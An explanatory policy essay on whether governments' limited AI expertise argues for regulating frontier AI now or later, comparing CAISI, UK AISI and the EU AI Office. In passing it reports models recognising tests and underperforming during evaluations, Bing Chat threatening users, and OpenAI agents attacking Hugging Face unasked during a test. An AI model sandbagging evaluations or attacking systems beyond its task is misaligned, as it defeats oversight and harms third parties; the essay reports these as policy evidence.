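# Government technical capacity and the urgency of AI policy

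## What technical capacity is and why it bears on when to act

Technical capacity is a government's ability to understand, test and make decisions about AI systems. Some public institutions struggle to build it. Some people who study AI policy see this shortage as a reason for governments to legislate soon, while others see it as a reason to hold off. The dispute matters more because the technology keeps changing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

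Officials feel a shortage of technical capacity most when a developer reports that its new model can do something dangerous. They could warn banks and hospitals, ask the company to hold the model back, seek an order against it, or do nothing. The right choice depends on whether the claim is true, and the company may exaggerate a capability to impress customers or play it down to keep regulators away. If nobody in the office can test the model, officials have to trust the company or guess.

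In April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security vulnerabilities better than most humans, and gave access only to 12 US technology companies and some 40 other organisations. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico asked, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something from those talks about how the model worked, but it could not test the model. In Britain the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) but has no regulatory powers, ran the model itself and published its findings the same month. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a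 network, and it did so in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute added that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

### The six parts

The difference was that the BSI did not have access to the model. It is a specialist agency with plenty of people who understand computer security, so a lack of expertise does not explain the difference. Technical capacity has six parts (staff, money, computing power, access to unreleased models, legal authority and independence), and a government can be strong in one and weak in another.

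The size of an agency's staff is a poor measure of whether it has the right people. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is backed by statute and had more than 125 employees by April 2026. But in the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder, key leadership posts were empty, rigid pay scales put off candidates from the private sector, and hiring took so many months that applicants accepted other jobs.

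The United States is home to the leading AI developers but spends very little on examining their products. Its testing centre in the Commerce Department was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Below, CAISI refers to this body under any of its names. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

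Without enough computing power to repeat a test, a government may miss what a model can do. In the British test, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, or 30 per cent. At that rate, an office with only enough computing power for one run would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing the model fail, and an office with enough for three would see only failures about a third of the time. Either office might then mistakenly tell its minister that the model cannot do the task. The EU has the legal power to supervise models, but The Decoder counts computing power among the resources in which Europe still lags.

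UK AISI shows that even a well-funded agency can be denied access to models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting the institute test it first, and Bloomberg reported that the White House had told Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold models until US authorities judged them secure. Washington relented in October. Asked whether the arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent such arrangements are.

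That episode stems from a lack of legal authority. The institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so a developer can decline. The EU has had nearly the opposite experience. In the spring of 2026 the Commission spent weeks asking for access to Mythos without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. A Commission spokesman then said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure that it received access if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, as TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported. The timing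 fits the idea that legal powers help governments get access, though the months of talks beforehand may explain it just as well. Legal authority also has limits. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the market, and the Act's duties normally take effect on market release.

The last part, independence, is the hardest to measure. Sources told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official quoted in CNA's *US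 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributed the move of the centre's leaders to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might both increase the centre's budget and make its results less credible. Independence from developers also matters, because a tester that relies on companies to volunteer their models has some reason not to annoy them.

### What the developer knows, and what nobody knows

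AI companies already have much of the information that officials want. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include the data used to train a model, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves). Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. This is information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows much more about a system than the government overseeing it. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, since disclosure can reveal trade secrets or weaken security, but secrecy can also hide practices such as the use of unlicensed training data.

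Developers do not fully understand their models either. They cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and researchers often cannot trace why a model produces a particular output. Tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when evaluated. Even a government with the best evaluators would face the same uncertainty.

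The
 claim that "the government does not understand AI" conflates two gaps. The first is between what the government knows and what developers know, and a government can narrow it by spending money and passing disclosure laws. The second is between what developers know and what is true about AI, and it closes only as the science improves. Governments can pay for research, but they cannot legislate its results. Anyone who proposes waiting until the government understands AI should therefore say which gap they mean.

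### Three accounts of why governments act late

Technology tends to change faster than the law, which scholars of technology regulation call the pacing problem. It leaves some rules outdated and some problems with no rule at all. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives an example of each. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a state-of-the-art reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Had SB 1047 become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold. As an example of a missing rule, Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a model as capable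 as Mythos Preview to the public without warning and without breaking any law.

One proposed remedy for outdated thresholds is to let an agency write and update the definition. That seems sensible, but it requires an agency with the technical capacity to tell when the definition is out of date.

The pacing problem concerns speed, but in 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a difficulty that would exist even if legislatures were quick. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this knowledge comes late because a young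 technology is still changing and its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and build institutions around it.

Technical capacity eases this dilemma but does not resolve it. Staff, computing power and access let a government learn some things earlier, and standing legal authority makes later control easier. However, the early knowledge is mostly about capabilities. A laboratory can measure whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but not what happens to a labour market or a school system once hundreds of millions of people use the model. Collingridge proposed answers that do not rely on forecasting, including keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected, and managing entrenchment before a technology becomes too hard to change. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect these answers.

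Bengio and colleagues call the current AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change fast, while evidence about risks and remedies emerges slowly. A government may entrench useless or harmful measures if it acts on thin evidence, or leave society exposed if it waits for conclusive evidence. They trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information asymmetry, and add that weak institutions and competition between companies make it worse. Evidence also ages quickly. Their own report came out in February 2026 but drew on work published before December 2025, so it could not take account of Mythos Preview.

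The report makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma by itself does not favour either side. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, interprets it as ruling out both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions on speculative grounds. That is reasonable, but nearly everyone in the debate could agree with it, since few people think they hold either position.

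### What counts as acting

"Acting" can mean at least five things, which differ in cost, how easily a government can reverse them and how much technical capacity they require.

The mildest kind of government action is gathering information. Under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the most advanced AI developers report the results of their safety tests and the measures protecting their models from theft. Winter and Bullock, who favour such rules, estimate that about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. The proposal did not go ahead after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Protecting employees who report dangers to an agency is also a way of gathering information. Hiring and equipping government staff is a separate kind of action, which costs taxpayers money but costs developers almost nothing.

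Light duties on companies include publishing their safety policies and undergoing audits. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks, and a legislature could add audits to check that a company follows its own plan. Strict duties include a ban on some kinds of research, or a licensing system like the one for new medicines, in which a company must show that a model is safe before it may build or release it. Licensing places the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody in government still has to judge the proof, so it probably demands more technical capacity than any of the other measures.

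Governments can also act by emergency order. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (CEPS, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered two Anthropic models offline three days after the public release of one of them, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). TNW describes the measure as temporary export restrictions. Such an order needs hardly any preparation, so a government without technical capacity can issue one as easily as a government with plenty. But the order may be the wrong one, and the government has only days to work out whether it is.

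Some proposals fit more than one of these kinds. A legislature passes an if-then rule early, but the rule takes effect only if a trigger later occurs, such as a model passing a specified danger test. The rule works only if someone can tell that the trigger has occurred.

### One premise, two conclusions

Given these distinctions, both of the opposed arguments seem incomplete. The argument for speed is that government understands AI poorly and should therefore impose binding rules on developers now. That conclusion also requires that serious harm may come before government understands AI well, that the harm would be hard to undo, and that some rule available today would reduce it even though the people writing it understand little. The third claim is the most contestable. Its defenders can reply that rules should require developers to test, document and disclose, because developers know the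 most.

The argument for delay starts from the same premise but also needs to show that a rule made in ignorance would do more harm than no rule over the same period, and that waiting will improve understanding in time to use it. In support of the first claim, Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 act of Congress on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They add that regulatory regimes tend to persist, so a mistaken rule is hard to withdraw. The second claim looks weaker. An office with no staff and no access to models learns little by waiting, and Winter and Bullock themselves argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable has probably started too late.

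A government's poor understanding of AI does not by itself settle whether it should act now or wait. That depends on how fast harm could arrive compared with how fast the government can learn, and on whether acting too early or too late would be harder to reverse. It also depends on the kind of action. Poor understanding is a serious objection to a detailed licensing code, but it makes little sense as an objection to collecting information, which would improve that understanding.

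Four views have formed around these questions. The first favours binding rules now, meaning legal duties on developers that a public authority can enforce, and would build the government's expertise afterwards. The second, which the libertarian writer Adam Thierer represents, would have government enforce existing law, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave developers alone. The third, Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality", would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate later. The fourth would rely on independent evaluators and auditors, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, so that government need not match the developers' expertise, although someone in government would still have to judge whether the auditors were any good.

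## How much AI expertise governments have now

CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office are the public bodies most clearly responsible for frontier models in their jurisdictions. CAISI is short of money and legal authority, UK AISI has no legal authority, and the EU AI Office has had trouble hiring.

### Three institutes compared

Press reports disagree about how far CAISI's funding trails that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. The Associated Press's one-eighth ratio counts only the $10 million a year that Congress appropriates. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, but it also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. It spreads the loan over two years, which brings CAISI's 2026 total to about $15 million. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, $80 million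 and a little under $90 million, and rounding or exchange rates could explain the remaining difference.

The lower figure for CAISI is a better guide to what the centre can rely on. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calls the loan an award but says the fund generally expects agencies to repay it from later savings or appropriations. It is hard to see what savings a testing centre would make. CAISI's regular appropriation stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although a bill in Congress would double it. By comparison, the technology fund also gave the State Department $18.2 million to use generative AI in diplomacy.

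| | CAISI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026; about $15 million with the loan | About $80–90 million, implied by the two press ratios | No comparable figure |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's, according to Transformer | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125 in April 2026; technical share unknown |
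| Pay ceiling | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No comparable figure; rigid pay scales put off private-sector candidates in 2025 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements; interrupted in September 2026, restored in October | Limited: the AI Act's duties normally start at market release |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

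Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The $10 million is a congressional appropriation. The British budget was calculated from two American press reports, so an official figure in sterling would be better. The staff ratio comes only from Transformer, which gives no headcount for either institute. Japan and Singapore have also set up AI safety institutes, but this section lacks comparable figures for them.

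If UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff, it spends up to twice as much per employee. That would leave it more for salaries and computing power, though neither press report breaks down the spending.

CAISI's small staff includes excellent people. Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend). But UK AISI has the stronger public record. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only suggestive, since CAISI may have found problems that the companies or the government chose not to publish.

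The British institute also seems to have more influence. Neither body can give developers orders, so personal connections may explain the difference. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. CAISI's staff have had no such route to the president. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them.

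CAISI's strongest asset is probably its access to AI companies and their unreleased models. According to the Financial Express, it works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and its scientists examine models before release. The companies take part voluntarily. When the Trump administration set out the centre's tasks, the Commerce Department described it as industry's main point of contact for testing and said it would seek voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations. No statute defines these responsibilities, so an administration can change them without asking Congress.

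### CAISI's year

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the centre, replacing the word "safety" with "innovation". In 2026 the centre lost two directors and its freedom to publish, and then its name changed again.

In April the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House forced him out four days later. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Few people outside the developers have worked on frontier models, so a government that rules out developers' former employees has a much smaller pool to hire from. One can reasonably object to a developer's former employee running the office that tests its models, but the administration seems to have objected to one company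 in particular.

Burns's successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May the centre widened its access through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provided for evaluations of models before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the agreements, without explanation.

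CAISI's public reporting ended in June. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security, and within a week the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the government had put the order into effect. The Standing also reports that the order moves evaluation towards a classified system run by national security agencies. It is a minor outlet and that detail needs better support, but if it is right, CAISI stands to lose evaluation work as well, because the Commerce Department had assigned it the unclassified evaluations.

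Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected within the month. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents the reports as helping American competitiveness. The office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the centre's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

The halt was not complete. The centre's page on the NIST website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Wall Street Journal's report. This is only one case, but an exception for Chinese models with openly available weights would make sense for the administration. Publishing such an assessment reveals no American company's secrets and may discourage American firms from using a Chinese product. If that is the practice, Americans cannot read their government's assessments of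 the American models that most of them use.

Fall resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to head NIST. That month the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. CAISI tests models for such vulnerabilities, among other things, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the centre was not on the list of participants.

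The centre was renamed for a second time in the autumn, becoming CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the new name does not mean that the centre now studies more advanced systems. The NIST website lists among the centre's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is ordinary work for a trade department, but it is odd for a laboratory whose findings those governments might want to rely on.

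### Moving closer to the White House

In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to the report, the two men became involved around April, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited them to manage the centre jointly. The Associated Press's account of informal reporting followed in November.

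Some people hope that the move will bring CAISI prominence and money, and the hope for prominence is reasonable. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect when the government restricted two Anthropic models in June, a decision that Transformer attributes to a struggle among people the president listens to. Officials who work alongside Kratsios might at least be present for the next such decision. As for money, Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

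Critics worry about secrecy as well as altered findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. On his account, the public could lose out even if the centre does honest work, because only a few officials could ever see it.

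So far the critics have more evidence. If The Information's dates are right, the White House had been helping to run the centre for about seven months when the Associated Press published its story in November. In that period the centre lost a permanent director and much of its public output, while its appropriation stayed at $10 million. Budgets take longer than seven months to change, so it is too early to rule out the promised benefits.

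The arrangement also depends on who holds the White House posts. Cairncross lost his in November. Trump supported the firing because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the change quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story. Senators had raised his lack of cyber experience before they confirmed him. On 23 November a White House official said that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would fill in until the Senate confirmed a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy. If the reporting line survives, an acting director who has another full-time job now answers in part to Clayton.

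### The rest of the civil service

Most officials who need to understand AI work outside testing institutes, in jobs such as buying software for a benefits office or deciding whether a hospital system may use a diagnostic tool. For the United States, the best measurements come from Brookings. It examined federal job listings since 2016, the AI use inventories that agencies must file, and White House budget office memoranda, and it interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies.

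Federal agencies posted more than 56,000 technical jobs over that period, and only about 1,600 of them, just under 3 per cent, mentioned AI skills. The number of AI listings rose for most of that time, from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when they made up around 8 per cent of technical posts. Much of the late growth came from a hiring drive that President Biden ordered in October 2023, which was due to bring in about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and 500 more over the following year.

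Hiring then slowed. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when Brookings published the figure, agencies posted 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. That is roughly 10 a month, down from 26 a month in 2024, although the two counts may use slightly different definitions.

The government also dismissed staff in early 2025, when many of its AI specialists were among the easiest people to remove. Federal employees have few protections while on probation, which can last up to three years, and at least a quarter of all the AI listings dated from 2024 or later. Brookings points to departures from the US Digital Service and cuts at 18F, two teams of government technologists, but could not establish how many AI specialists left, which is probably the most important missing figure on the US government's AI expertise.

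Job listings are an imperfect measure of AI expertise. They count vacancies rather than staff, so they miss employees who have learned about AI on the job. Some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption do not mention AI. Most of the advertised AI jobs involve using AI in government, which takes different skills from judging whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. A country could therefore have thousands of AI specialists but almost none who can make that judgment.

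Agencies are using far more AI while advertising for fewer people who understand it. They reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Some of that growth reflects clearer reporting rules, but Brookings thinks much of it is probably real. Contractors worked on 72 per cent of the fully operational systems for which agencies gave development details. Outside help is normal in government technology, but an agency that buys a system still needs someone who can tell whether it works.

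The inventories also give a rough indication of whether agencies can oversee the AI they use. For "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is the principal basis for a decision, the budget office requires information on testing, monitoring and appeals. In 2025, the entries for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of this information. A shortage of expertise is one explanation. Agencies may also have had the information but not filed it, since there seem to be few consequences for leaving it out.

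### Congress

The US Congress has less technical help of its own than it once did. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its committees on science and technology, and stopped funding the office in 1995. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, have taken on part of that work. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019.

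The GAO can do useful work on AI, such as reviewing policy documents. Brookings cites a GAO report that found the budget office's guidance to agencies did not fully address privacy. But testing a frontier model requires access and computing power that auditors do not normally have. Congress depends on the executive branch or the companies for evidence from such tests, which is one reason the halt to CAISI's publications mattered on Capitol Hill. No congressional office could easily have produced the report that Budd's letter cites.

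The same dependence affects decisions about CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill on the centre's funding, believes it will eventually need about $100 million a year. But he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying it was not possible to know exactly what the centre would need, FedScoop reported. His uncertainty shows how hard it is for a legislature with little expertise of its own to decide how much to buy.

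### What the developers have

Governments are further behind on AI than they were on some earlier technologies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which came out of government laboratories such as Los Alamos, and with the early internet, which grew out of Pentagon research. The state employed or paid many of the people who understood those technologies best, whereas private companies built AI and hired the experts.

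Egan and colleagues cite an expectation that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, which is 32,000 times CAISI's appropriation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of this money buys data centres, and testing a model costs far less than training one. Comparing CAISI's budget with what developers spend on testing their models for dangerous capabilities would be more informative, but there is no good public total for that spending.

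Computing power is a closer comparison, since government testers need it too. According to Egan and colleagues, the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the private sector owns almost 94 per cent of that. That leaves about 6 per cent for everyone else, including universities, the military and any office that wants to repeat a developer's experiment.

The government can check products in other industries without matching the companies' resources. The Associated Press cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets safety standards. The agency is much smaller than the car industry, but it knows what to measure. There is no equivalent of the crash test yet for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps without human prompting). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist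 who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods covered only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. More money for CAISI would pay for more tests, but somebody would still have to work out which tests to run.

Of the developers' advantages, higher pay affects government staffing most directly. Kratsios told the House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and he preferred to bring talented people in for limited "tours of duty". Nobody in the debate seems to dispute that developers pay better, but the gap is hard to estimate without figures for official pay ceilings and comparable company salaries. Some people accept the lower pay anyway. Christiano came to CAISI after working at OpenAI, and Burns was willing to leave a career at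 Anthropic for a government job, though it lasted only four days.

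## The case for binding rules now

Governments are short of AI experts and cannot easily outbid developers for them. Supporters of binding rules treat this as a reason to regulate soon, because they expect an agency with real powers to learn faster than one without. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause some harms that nobody can undo.
2. The time between the first warning and such a harm is getting shorter.
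3. Legislatures take years to pass a major law and put it into effect.
4. So a government that waits for conclusive evidence of danger will probably have no working rule when it needs one.
5. Agencies learn about an industry mainly by supervising it, which means that expertise tends to follow legal authority.
6. So a government that waits for expertise before it regulates will stay short of expertise.
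7. A shortage of expertise is therefore a reason to pass binding rules now.

Few supporters of immediate binding rules make the whole argument. AI developers tend to stress that time is short, while academics tend to stress that agencies learn by supervising. Each point is weak without the other. If agencies learn nothing from supervising, a rule made hastily because time is short will probably be a bad one. If there is plenty of time, agencies can wait until next year to start learning by supervising.

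### Harm, warning time and slow laws

The argument from irreversible harm is that a legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, but it cannot undo the deaths if it fails to pass a necessary one and a terrorist uses AI to start a pandemic. Winter and Bullock point out that regulatory regimes tend to persist, so a mistaken rule may last for decades. This narrows the difference between the two mistakes, but a large difference remains.

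Only some of the harms people worry about are irreversible. Deaths are, and so is the leak of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall the copies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might take over the internet with a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That risk is a good reason to regulate AI, although the harm would not strictly be irreversible, because people could eventually clean or replace the computers.

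A clean safety record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. They fear that a government that looks only at observed harm will feel confident about AI until a similar disaster occurs. The warning is fair, but a regulator that gave a clean record no weight could never relax a rule.

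Amodei has two reasons for thinking time is running out. First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster since the summer of 2026. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI is more guarded about the first reason. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", though he added that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Both men work for companies that gain when people think their products are powerful.

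Congress legislates slowly. An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Liccardo of California notes that Congress has debated how to protect children online since the late 1990s, and that those children now have children of their own. But Liccardo thinks that hurrying to regulate AI in the traditional way would fail, because even the developers cannot explain everything their models do. States can be quicker. California's governor signed a transparency law, SB 53, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

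If serious harm may be 6 to 12 months away, as some supporters of binding rules argue, even a major law that Congress starts today may come too late, because such laws take years. Amodei accepts that legislation takes time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Supporters can reply that a late rule may still prevent later harms, and that a forecast of 6 to 12 months could easily be wrong. But if time is short, they should prefer rules that work quickly, such as a duty to report incidents, to a new licensing agency that would take years to set up.

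The government can also restrict AI developers while binding rules are delayed. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. If that is right, American developers already face binding decisions without published rules. With a statute, they would at least know what they had to prove.

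### Whether expertise follows authority

Legal authority could help an agency learn. The agency can compel companies to hand over information they would otherwise withhold. Its staff see the same problem at several companies and get better at noticing when an answer is evasive. Talented people may also prefer to work at an agency whose findings have consequences.

Casper and colleagues argue that binding rules would help produce evidence about AI's risks. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but didn't publish a report on what had caused it. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing dangers down, since a document showing that they knew of a risk can help a plaintiff in court. A government that waits for evidence is therefore waiting partly for evidence that companies have good reason not to produce,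 and a demand for "evidence-based policy" can delay the rules that would generate it.

Casper and colleagues argue for fairly mild rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules improve understanding and usually cost little.

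They list 15 goals for such rules, including protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, document security measures and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine. Britain and the United States had each fully met one, by setting up a testing institute.

This is a good argument for process rules but not for licensing, so the numbered argument's conclusion about "binding rules" is too broad. Even under process rules, someone has to read what developers send. An agency without experts could collect risk reports for years without noticing what the companies had left out. Casper and colleagues rely partly on the public and the courts to catch such omissions by comparing different developers' documents.

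Supporters of a government power to block models need evidence that the models are dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might well have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers, so his company supported transparency instead. He now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview have convinced him that the risks are here. His case for strict rules is that people understand the dangers better than they did in 2024.

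Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and American car safety is one test of whether agencies learn by supervising. In September 1966 Congress passed a law creating the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and required the first safety standards by the end of the following January. The new agency had no time to do research, so Congress told it to start from existing standards. It borrowed heavily from the Society of Automotive Engineers and from the government's rules for the cars it bought. The borrowed rules still did some good, since they required seat belts in new cars from 1968.

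The agency then tried to require airbags or other devices that would protect people who had not buckled up, and carmakers sued. In 1972, in Chrysler v. Department of Transportation, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could demand technology the industry had not yet perfected. But the agency had described its crash-test dummy so loosely that two dummies meeting the description might give different results. The following year the agency adopted a detailed specification for a dummy that General Motors had developed.

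The agency did get its authority before much of its expertise, and it learned to specify a crash test partly because it had to defend a rule in court. But this took seven years, and a carmaker supplied the crucial instrument. Cars were also an easier subject than AI, because around 50,000 American road deaths a year gave the agency plenty of data and a car built in 1973 was not very different from one built in 1966. One favourable case cannot show that authority usually produces expertise, and if an AI agency took seven years to design its first sound test, it would by then be testing for the wrong things.

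Today's AI institutes fit the claim less well. UK AISI built its record without legal powers, while the EU AI Office struggled to hire even though a statute backs it. Money and flexible hiring seem to matter more than legal power in attracting good people, though legal power probably matters more in getting access to models.

### What its supporters ask for

These texts ask for very different things, though people often group them together as calls for regulation. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies signed in July 2026, is the easiest to misread. They urged the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explained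 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for licensing, or for a slowdown now. In practice, their request is closer to Winter and Bullock's strategy of building capacity first than to a demand for binding rules.

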